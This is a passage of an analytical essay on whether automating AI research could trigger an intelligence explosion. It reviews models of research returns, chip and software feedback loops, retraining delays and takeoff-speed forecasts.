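| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays are far longer than 20 per cent because, in the simulation, AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The 20 per cent figure is for a case in which companies have already shortened their runs as progress sped up. Retraining delays later progress more when automation is more sudden. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or companies find large improvements that don't require retraining.

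The note describes itself as rough, and its simulation may understate the delay. In the simulation, half of the compute trains the AI continuously, so the AI improves a little every day. A company that had to finish a training run before using the new model would get no benefit until then. The answer also assumes that developers can divide a training run among their chips well enough to halve its length. If the steps have to happen in order, as Trammell says many do, better efficiency might save compute without saving as much time.

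Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually, but software may reach its efficiency limit first. Suppose software efficiency can improve a millionfold on a fixed stock of chips, which is about twenty doublings. If training time has to halve once for every six doublings, it falls from 100 days to about ten. Training would then never reach a minimum of one day, but a minimum of a month would end the acceleration partway through.

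Retraining therefore looks more like a delay than a barrier, as long as companies can keep shortening their runs. Even if training were instantaneous, the acceleration could stop if research required large experiments or if companies couldn't coordinate more researchers. More chips would allow more experiments, but they wouldn't make the work easier to divide or shorten the steps that have to happen in order. Faster chips would shorten those steps, but somebody would first have to design and build them.

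## Research on chips and the growth of hardware

Better hardware takes longer to put to use than better software, but AI systems could still do a lot of useful work on hardware. They could design chips, improve the manufacturing process, and help companies build more chip factories and data centres.

### From an idea to a working chip

Chip designers decide which circuits a chip should contain, arrange them on its surface and simulate the result. They do nearly all of this on computers, so AI systems could take part without robots. But a leading chip usually takes more than a year to design, and a factory needs several more months to make the first copies. If those copies contain a fault that the simulations missed, the designers have to correct it and wait for the factory to make new ones.

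A new chip design also doesn't speed up the chips a company already has. Suppose a company has a million chips and buys another million over the next year. If the new ones are twice as fast, the company ends the year with 50 per cent more compute than if it had bought the old kind. Software that doubled efficiency would double what all two million chips could do.

Improving the manufacturing process takes more physical work than designing chips. Researchers change the materials, the equipment or the order of the steps, make test chips and measure how many of them work. A new generation of the process has usually taken two years or more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such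 as drug development. Manufacturing research seems closer to drug development than chip design, which is more like mathematics, so AI may speed it up less.

New chip factories take longest, because they need several years of construction and equipment deliveries to reach full output. A data centre may take only a year or two, but it also needs chips and electricity. AI could improve the plans and find ways round shortages, and it might eventually control construction robots, but this wouldn't eliminate the delay.

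Despite these delays, hardware has grown quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and that spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last ten years. Together these increase the stock of compute almost fourfold each year, while algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold. Most of the growth in hardware has therefore come from buying more chips rather than making better ones.

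### Why chip research has had high returns

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, in a given area of chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Density grew far more than the number of researchers, so returns diminished less than the increase in researchers alone suggests. At this pace, density doubles about twenty times in four decades, a roughly million-fold increase. An 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings. Dividing twenty by four gives an r of about 5, far higher than the estimates for most kinds of software. With the r of 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, the same 18-fold increase in effort would have raised productivity only about 2.5-fold.

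The result might partly reflect who counts as a chip researcher. Progress in optics, chemistry and design software has also helped chipmakers, and leaving out some of that work would make r look too high. Compute per dollar matters more for AI than density does, although the two have grown at similar rates.

A more serious doubt is whether the high returns will continue. The smallest parts of today's transistors are only a few dozen atoms across, so chipmakers can't keep shrinking them for long. They can stack circuits in layers or design chips for particular calculations instead, but nobody knows whether these methods will yield as much improvement as shrinking did.

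A high r doesn't guarantee fast progress. If AI supplied ten times as much research effort and none of it was duplicated, transistor density could double every ten weeks under the Jones equation, but no factory could change its manufacturing process that often.

### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known result concerns layout, the step in which designers arrange a chip's components. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes a Google system that learned to place large blocks of circuitry by trial and error, with a score for each finished layout. The paper reports that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could need months. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, to design several generations of its AI chip, the TPU.

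Other specialists disputed how good Google's method was. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and compared it with existing alternatives. One was simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Simulated annealing did at least as well as Google's method in most of their tests.

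Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that this test was unfair because the critics had left out pre-training, in which the system first practises on other chips, and had used much less compute. *Nature*, which published the original paper, reviewed it after the criticism and added further information in 2024 but did not withdraw it.

The disagreement is hard to settle because Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips, whose designs it keeps secret. Google still uses the method, which is good evidence that it works, but not that it works much better than a well-run older method. That comparison matters for an intelligence explosion because chipmakers already had the older methods.

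Even if Google is right, layout is only one step in producing a chip. If a chip takes two years to get from the first plans to a data centre and layout takes three months of that, instant layout would save an eighth of the time.

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved a circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices. It removed bits that the circuit didn't need. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct answers, and Google planned to include the change in a future TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that other design software, used at a later stage, had independently found the same simplification. The result shows that a language model can safely edit a real chip design, but this edit may have added nothing to the finished chip.

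Both systems worked on parts of chip design where a computer can score each attempt. Neither chose what kind of chip to build or made factories faster. So far, AI seems to have contributed less to chips than to software, though companies may not publish their best results.

### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* separates the software loop from two others. In the chip technology loop, AI finds ways to make better chips, which companies can use to run more or better AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps produce more chips, which run more AI.

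| Loop | Typical delay before an improvement is useful | What would eventually stop it | Forethought's odds that the loop could sustain acceleration by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None, or up to a few months for retraining | The most that software can get out of the existing chips | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Months for a design, years for a manufacturing process | Physical limits on the size and energy use of circuits | about 65% |
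| Chip production | Years for new factories | Shortages of energy, materials and land | about 80% |

The loops most likely to accelerate AI progress also have the longest delays. If Forethought is right, AI progress is quite likely to accelerate eventually, but less likely to accelerate within a few months. The percentages are judgements, and it would be a mistake to combine them as if the loops were independent, because all of the loops require AI that can do most of the work.

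The production loop can drive fast growth even if research yields almost nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu also model their economy of machines and AI workers with technology held fixed. They estimate that enough hardware to match one human brain's computation costs about $15,000, though estimates of how much the brain computes are very uncertain. If an AI on that hardware did as much work as an average American, the economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year by investing at least a fifth of its output.

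That growth would be fast but steady. Doubling all the workers and machines doubles output, which keeps the growth rate constant. Any further improvement in technology would accelerate growth, so diminishing returns in research would have to be extreme to prevent it. But output may not double if the economy runs short of something it can't build more of, such as land.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and getting results reduce growth only slightly. This is more convincing for moderate growth than for an explosion, because factory delays matter most when AI would otherwise improve fastest. In a simple version of their model with an average delay of two years, growth of 30 per cent a year falls to about 21 per cent, while tenfold growth a year falls to about 2.3-fold.

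The recent growth in hardware spending also can't continue for long unless AI makes the economy much larger. If spending kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, after ten years it would be about 9,500 times as high, far more than the whole world now produces.

### How the loops combine

Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that a company spends a fixed amount on hardware. Research effort then doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles or the compute a dollar buys doubles. If new chips could replace old ones immediately, progress would accelerate whenever:

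r (software) + r (chips) > 1

If each doubling of research effort led to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of compute per dollar, neither gain alone would double research effort again, but the two together would more than double it.

If r for chips is about 5, the condition holds even if software research yields nothing. This argument's main weakness is its assumption that AI does all the chip research, including the physical experiments.

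*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for explosive growth in networks of research fields that help one another. The model includes a technological loop between the fields and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all the software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

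A rough calculation shows how 5 per cent could be enough. If AI supplies 5 per cent of the effort in chip research, doubling AI labour might raise the total effort by 0.05 doublings. With an r of 5, that would produce 0.25 doublings in chip density. Adding 0.25 to the r of 0.83 for Stockfish gives 1.08, just above the threshold.

But this assumes that extra AI labour on a few tasks can keep making up for slow progress on the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, then unlimited free AI labour on 5 per cent of the tasks can raise chip research by at most 14 per cent. With an r of 5, this would yield almost one doubling of density and no more. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the result depends on AI's share of chip research rising well above 5 per cent.

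Cunningham and colleagues give a condition with a larger role for money. They assume that when output rises, the stocks of compute and data eventually grow in proportion. Their equation has five elasticities besides the fishing-out effect, β, if some of the inputs are grouped together:

(a × m)/β + y × t + (a × y × x)/β > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Rise in AI capabilities from 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 1% |
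| m | Rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement from 1% more capable AI | 0.5% |
| y | Rise in output from 1% more capable AI | 0.5% |
| t | Rise in capabilities from 1% more training compute and data | 0.6% |
| x | Rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement from 1% more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers | 0.6% |
| β | Fishing-out effect | 1 |

The first term is the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, and it equals 0.5 with these values. The second term adds 0.3 and represents a company selling better AI, spending the revenue on compute and data, and training a still better model. The last term adds another 0.3 and represents spending the revenue on compute that researchers use to improve algorithms.

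The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though no single channel or pair of channels reaches 1. A fairly small change would reverse this result. If y were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.98, and progress would not sustain its own acceleration.

Even if the total fell slightly short of the threshold, feedback would still speed up growth considerably. If the number of human researchers or some other outside input grows steadily, a total of 0.5 makes capabilities grow twice as fast in the long run as they would without feedback, and a total of 0.8 makes them grow five times as fast. Observers might find it hard to distinguish such growth from self-sustaining acceleration.

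The middle term doesn't depend on algorithm research. Even if researchers had found every useful algorithm, a company could keep improving its AI by selling it and using the revenue to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output can mean either one company's revenue or the output of the whole economy, and that this loop is clearly already at work in individual companies. The loop is probably weaker for the industry as a whole. One company can buy many more chips without much effect on their price, but if every company tries to, prices rise until there are more factories.

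The equation has no term for research that makes chips better. Such research would help progress accelerate, because the same revenue would buy more compute. If a 1 per cent gain in AI capabilities led to chips that delivered 0.1 per cent more compute per dollar, this would almost make up for a fall in y from 0.5 to 0.4.

The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it may seem. Forethought based its odds on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues. Halperin worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues too. The models show that several weak loops can be enough together, but they can't show how strong the real loops are.

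### Can more chips replace better software?

If returns to software research fall, companies could try to compensate with more hardware. AI Impacts' *Research topic* lists whether this would work as an open question. Many tasks seem to allow a choice between poor software on a lot of hardware and good software on less. The combinations that perform equally well form what economists call an indifference curve.

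The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute the same performance takes, which assumes that such curves exist. The 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 shows that software can replace a great deal of hardware for something AI can already do, but it doesn't show that hardware could replace missing software for something no AI can do yet.

If chips are a good substitute for better software, diminishing returns in software research would slow AI progress without ending it. According to Genewein and colleagues' figures, hardware and software together have been doubling effective compute about every three and a half months. If software stopped improving, hardware alone would double it about every six months, as long as companies could keep raising their spending.

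AI might instead require both a certain amount of hardware and certain advances in software, with neither able to make up for the other. More chips would then achieve little until somebody made those advances. By that point, companies would already have the chips to run many copies of the AI, so a long period of slow progress could end suddenly.

AI Impacts also asks whether better hardware helps researchers improve software. More chips allow more and larger experiments, and several of the most valuable past methods gave larger savings at larger scale. If this effect is strong, software returns might fall while the stock of chips is fixed and recover when it grows. A software intelligence explosion could then fail, but a slower acceleration could follow at the pace at which new factories are built.

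These relationships may also differ so much between tasks that no general rule exists. AI Impacts lists this as one way its model could fail. It also lists the possibility that performance depends on details, such as the available training data, that a single "level" of hardware or software leaves out.

One test AI Impacts proposes is to take a problem that AI researchers worked on in the 1980s and solve it again with modern methods on hardware from that time. Another is to give students who know only the methods of the 1970s or 1980s access to modern hardware. AI Impacts guessed very roughly that each would take 2,000 hours of work. The second would be more useful here because it would show how much progress extra hardware allows when software has stopped improving.

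## What the models say about a sudden takeoff

A self-sustaining feedback loop can still take decades to matter if each turn of the loop takes years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Once each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to watch it grow and shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

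Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an analogy, not as evidence about AI. It illustrates what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI improves by putting its improvements back into research. Gains that need new chip factories resemble the late neutrons. An AI that could keep improving itself without new factories would be "prompt critical", and people would have far less time to react.

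### The older dispute

Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In a "fizzle", the gain from research rises only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, reinvesting that gain brings the work to 1,003 units and raises the gain to about 3.001, so improvement stops almost at once. In a "combustion", returns are close to one and growth speeds up gradually. In an "explosion", returns are well above one.

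He argues for the explosion partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to need exponentially more evolution. He also points out that people have never been able to use the profits of farming, science or computing to enlarge their own brains, whereas an AI could enlarge its own. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not skill at science, and that humans may owe their success to sharing inventions through language. Both replies weaken the inference from evolution, but even without them, the time evolution needed would be a poor guide to how many experiments an AI company needs.

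Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. On this view, a world full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries has produced roughly exponential growth for decades, and there is no reason to expect anything different if AI replaces them. No single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of the world's progress. This assumes returns near one for the economy as a whole. Hanson still predicted much faster growth, with the world economy coming to double every month to every year, compared with more than twenty years at 3 per cent growth.

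In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also says that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with occasional bigger ones, and that a few papers don't dominate citations in any academic field. He expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, which is hard to reconcile with how much AI research AI now does. But his point about small improvements doesn't depend on that forecast.

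The AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects gradual change. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. By this test, even a slow takeoff could involve growth of 19 per cent a year. The test makes no direct assumption about returns to research, but a takeoff counts as slow only if AI becomes useful and widely used well before it can double the economy in a year.

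A comment on the essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies Christiano's test to an economy where AI can simply replace people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent, so the economy has already doubled once and the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has hardly grown by then, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases, so a takeoff can count as fast under Christiano's test without any acceleration or jump in AI.

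History provides limited evidence about a sudden takeoff. Kokotajlo looked for times when the world economy accelerated without an intermediate stage like the one Christiano expects. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be an example, but the records are sparse.

AI Impacts assumed nothing about returns and asked how often any technology makes a sudden jump. It found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. It had verified around five examples and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished the investigation. The count excludes trivial cases in which a measure rises from zero, such as a company's first scooter sale. AI Impacts then examined ten or so reasons why AI might be an exception and found none convincing. In the post *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) adds that many people who had thought about the subject disagreed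 with her, so she was probably missing something.

This is a good reason to put a low probability on a jump before looking at AI in particular, but it is not evidence against a fast takeoff, because the survey did not count periods when progress accelerated smoothly.

### A simulated explosion

The most detailed attempt to quantify these scenarios is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises total thinking 900-fold. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on. A doubling of software means an improvement that helps the company as much as running twice as many copies of its AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three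 months and accounts for half of AI progress, with growing compute accounting for the rest. Eight doublings of software therefore equal one year of ordinary AI progress.

The outcome depends mainly on how much faster progress becomes on the first day, on the returns to research, and on how far software is from its limits.

Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers thought such a workforce would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times, which implies about 10 times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple formula gives 15 times: having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, choosing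 lower values than most of the estimates because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The workforce could be much larger than they assume. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and expert-level AI might take more computing power to run than the tested models.

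For the returns to research, Davidson and Houlden started from image recognition and made five adjustments:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Raise it, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Raise it, because developers also improve models after the main training stage | about 4 |
| Lower it, because compute for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
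| Lower it, because researchers no longer get new scales of compute with easy ideas to find | about 1.7 |
| Lower it, because returns will probably worsen before AI takes over | about 1.2 |

This r covers only thinking, since the compute for experiments is fixed. Progress accelerates if r is above one. Davidson and Houlden drew values of r between 0.4 and 3.6, so their 60 per cent chance of an initial acceleration follows from the range they chose.

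Most of the gap between the data and the final r of 1.2 comes from judgement. The second row doubles r, based on toy experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, r would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running costs alone at 1 to 2, but they don't apply the three reductions to that estimate. Doing so would lower it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

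The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over research needs about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than a person's:

| Possible improvement over human learning | Guessed gain |
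|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on how signals travel and connections change | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of existing human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of thoughts between copies | 3 to 10 times |

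Multiplying these gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, and arrive at a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. They acknowledge that this would far exceed any past gain in training efficiency they know of.

The simulation then gives these chances:

| AI progress, in years at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
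|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Six years of progress, twice the three years between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, would raise effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) a million-fold. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that this could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million far more capable ones that also think four times as fast.

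### Why the simulated explosion ends

Without a limit on software, an r above one would make progress infinite in finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r a little with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating once r falls below one. Measured in doublings, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit if r starts at 1.2, and more than halfway if it starts at 2.4. The steady decline is an assumption, and they say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because researchers need very large experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

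With every quantity at its median, their formula gives little acceleration. Progress starts eight times as fast as before, peaks about 30 per cent above that after roughly five months, and then slows. The first year brings a little over four years of AI progress, compared with four years if the pace had stayed at exactly eight times the old one.

In the typical case, the result therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up. A sixfold speed-up would fit three years of AI progress into one if progress didn't slow, and about 60 per cent of the range Davidson and Houlden chose lies above six, which is very close to their headline result of 57 per cent. Returns to research matter much more for the extreme outcomes, because fitting ten years into one requires r to stay high until software has improved by about ten orders of magnitude.

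Chan and colleagues' model works in almost the opposite way. It assumes no initial speed-up, so all of the gain comes from acceleration. Software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, making progress ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates and uses a λ of 1.4, although Ho and Whitfill consider values above one unrealistic. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold increase would take about three years. Chan and colleagues also leave out compute and assume that r never falls, so their figure describes what could happen if nothing slowed the acceleration.

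### Research taste and the years before full automation

Kokotajlo and other forecasters published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Forethought, its forecast relies less on r and more on how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. It then estimates how much AI would speed up each stage of that work. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* forecast.

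The speedup in that forecast depends heavily on research taste. A "superhuman coder", which matches the best programmers but is worse at choosing what to try, would speed up software progress about 5 times, while a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best people's judgement, would speed it up 417 times. Better choices reduce the need for experiments, which extra coders can't do. The 417 is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist, but the gap explains how two forecasters could agree about coding and still disagree about the takeoff.

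Davidson and Houlden don't model research taste separately. They describe their starting system as closer to the superhuman coder, and treat any later gain in judgement as equivalent to more copies. If more copies can't make up for poor judgement, their simulated progress will be too fast until AI's taste improves, and perhaps too slow afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste among the omissions from their own models.

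Davidson's earlier compute-centric model, from 2023, begins before AI can do all the research and includes partial automation, hardware research and growing investment in chips. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports its prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year.

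That sounds slower than the 2025 simulation mainly because the clock starts earlier. The 2025 version begins at full automation of AI research, after most of the gradual part is over. Davidson and Houlden also tried a variant in which AI's contribution to research grows over five years. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one hardly changes, at 59 per cent, while the chance of fitting in at least ten rises to 32 per cent. They suspect this is because they also gave the variant a higher r and more distant limits, to allow for the easy improvements still available at its earlier start.

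### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition is:

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

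They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5 because, among existing models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 is associated with a gain of 6.5 points. They assume that the same increase in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each new point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

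To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, and which scores 16 points lower. Studies had not clearly shown that the AI of early 2025 sped up engineering at all, while Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to raise research productivity roughly tenfold.

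The actual gain was probably less than 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 per cent per point. Faster employees don't speed up research as a whole by the same factor. The fourfold gain and the 16 points also come from two different models.

But 9 per cent is an average, and the most recent points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If the first eight points raised it only 1.5-fold, the last eight must have raised it by about 13 per cent each to reach a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In informal polls, Anthropic employees have put their gain as high as twelvefold. These polls don't show that such an acceleration has already started, because the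 answers are weak evidence and a newer model with a higher score would need a larger gain to meet the condition.

The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain, because it depends on the returns to research, r, for which published estimates vary widely. If r is 2, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, and the existing 9 per cent would be enough. If r is 0.5, it rises to about 31 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency across all stages of development has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold, which alone would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. The 6.5 figure could also be wrong, since it is based on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect at every scale.

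They also suggest a second way to estimate the middle factor, which gives a more sceptical answer. By an older estimate, one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the factor to reach 0.15, that share would have to be at least 50 per cent if the gain is 30 per cent, and 100 per cent if the gain is 15 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

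In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and a first draft, which seems right. The comparison of 9 with 15 is too uncertain to settle whether the loop has passed the threshold. The calibration is useful mainly for identifying what companies would have to measure. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. They cite this same work, so their statement doesn't add independent support.

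### Signs of acceleration so far

AI progress has sped up by some measures. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. AI doing AI research is unlikely to have caused the change, because the faster trend began before early 2025, and until then Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's new code. More compute and new training methods together seem a more likely cause.

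METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, in a period when Claude did much more of the work. That speedup could be the early part of an acceleration, but it could also come from buying chips and hiring as quickly as the leading companies have been. The estimate doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

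Measures of activity have risen even more. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research didn't necessarily move eight times as fast, because AI often writes longer code than a person would and researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, far below what Anthropic's staff reported.

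Forecasters have so far considered a sharp acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, was 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because such an AI could exist without tripling the pace of progress. But the experts answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, and might give higher figures now.

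### Why high returns don't make a jump

None of these simulations produces a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because high returns shorten the time between steps without making any single step larger. If r starts at 2.4 and everything else in Davidson and Houlden's formula stays at its median, the first four months produce roughly nine years of AI progress. The first doubling of software takes eleven days and the second about ten. Each doubling equals an eighth of a year of progress at the old rate, so the nine years consist of about seventy doublings.

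A discontinuity requires a single step worth many earlier ones. How likely that is depends on how much the value of ideas varies. If that value follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the chance that a new record is at least ten times as good as the old one is one in a thousand when α is 3 and one in ten when α is 1. If researchers draw their ideas independently, the returns to research, r, equal 1/α, so high returns and large jumps go together. But when each discovery makes the next one possible, r can be high even if every discovery is small.

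A single missing insight is the usual explanation for how a very large step could happen. AI Impacts considers the argument that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm, so that AI would improve enormously when somebody found it. It replies that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. The transformer is the most valuable known advance in language models, but its advantage grows with scale, so much of the gain arrived gradually as companies trained larger models. A comparable insight could have a more sudden effect today if it worked immediately on the huge stock of chips that companies already own.

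Being able to copy AI does not create a jump by itself. A company could run a million copies of the first human-level AI the day after it was built, but AI Impacts points out that they would normally replace a million copies of a slightly worse system, as happens with any new version of a program. Copying makes a jump matter more if the new system is already far better than the last.

A jump could also happen if AI research requires several abilities at once. If it requires ten skills and AI has only nine, improving those nine may make little difference until AI acquires the tenth. By then it might be far better than people at the other nine. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, because companies can usually use a partly capable system alongside people. This objection is strong for AI research today, where people and AI already share most projects, but weaker if the last skill holds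 back everything else.

Finally, infrequent releases could make smooth progress inside a company look like a jump to outsiders. If a single release contained ten years' worth of progress, it would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large discontinuity on any public measure, even though there would be no discontinuity in the company's own records.

The table below puts different values into Davidson and Houlden's formula. Unless otherwise noted, software progress starts eight times as fast as before, its limit is 11 years of progress away, and the stock of chips is fixed. The bottlenecks row assumes research effort can never more than double, and the hardware row adds the half-year of progress that growing compute has recently provided each year. The figures are no more reliable than the assumed initial speed-up, but they show how much the other conditions matter.

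| Case | AI progress in the first year, in years at the recent rate | Resulting takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Returns below one (r = 0.6) | about 1.5 | Fast at first, then slower with every doubling |
| Returns near one (r = 1 to 1.2) | about 3 to 4.5 | Fast for a year or so, with little or no acceleration |
| Returns well above one (r = 2.4) | about 10 | Accelerates for months, then slows sharply near the limit |
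| High returns but a low ceiling (r = 2.4, limit two years away) | just under 2 | A burst that is nearly over within four months |
| A binding bottleneck | at most 1 | A short spurt, then the pace of the slowest necessary task |
| Returns below one, with growing hardware | about 2 | Slows at first, but can accelerate over years if software, chips and investment together pass the threshold |
| One missing advance, with the chips to use it already in place | depends on the advance | A discontinuity, whatever the value of r |
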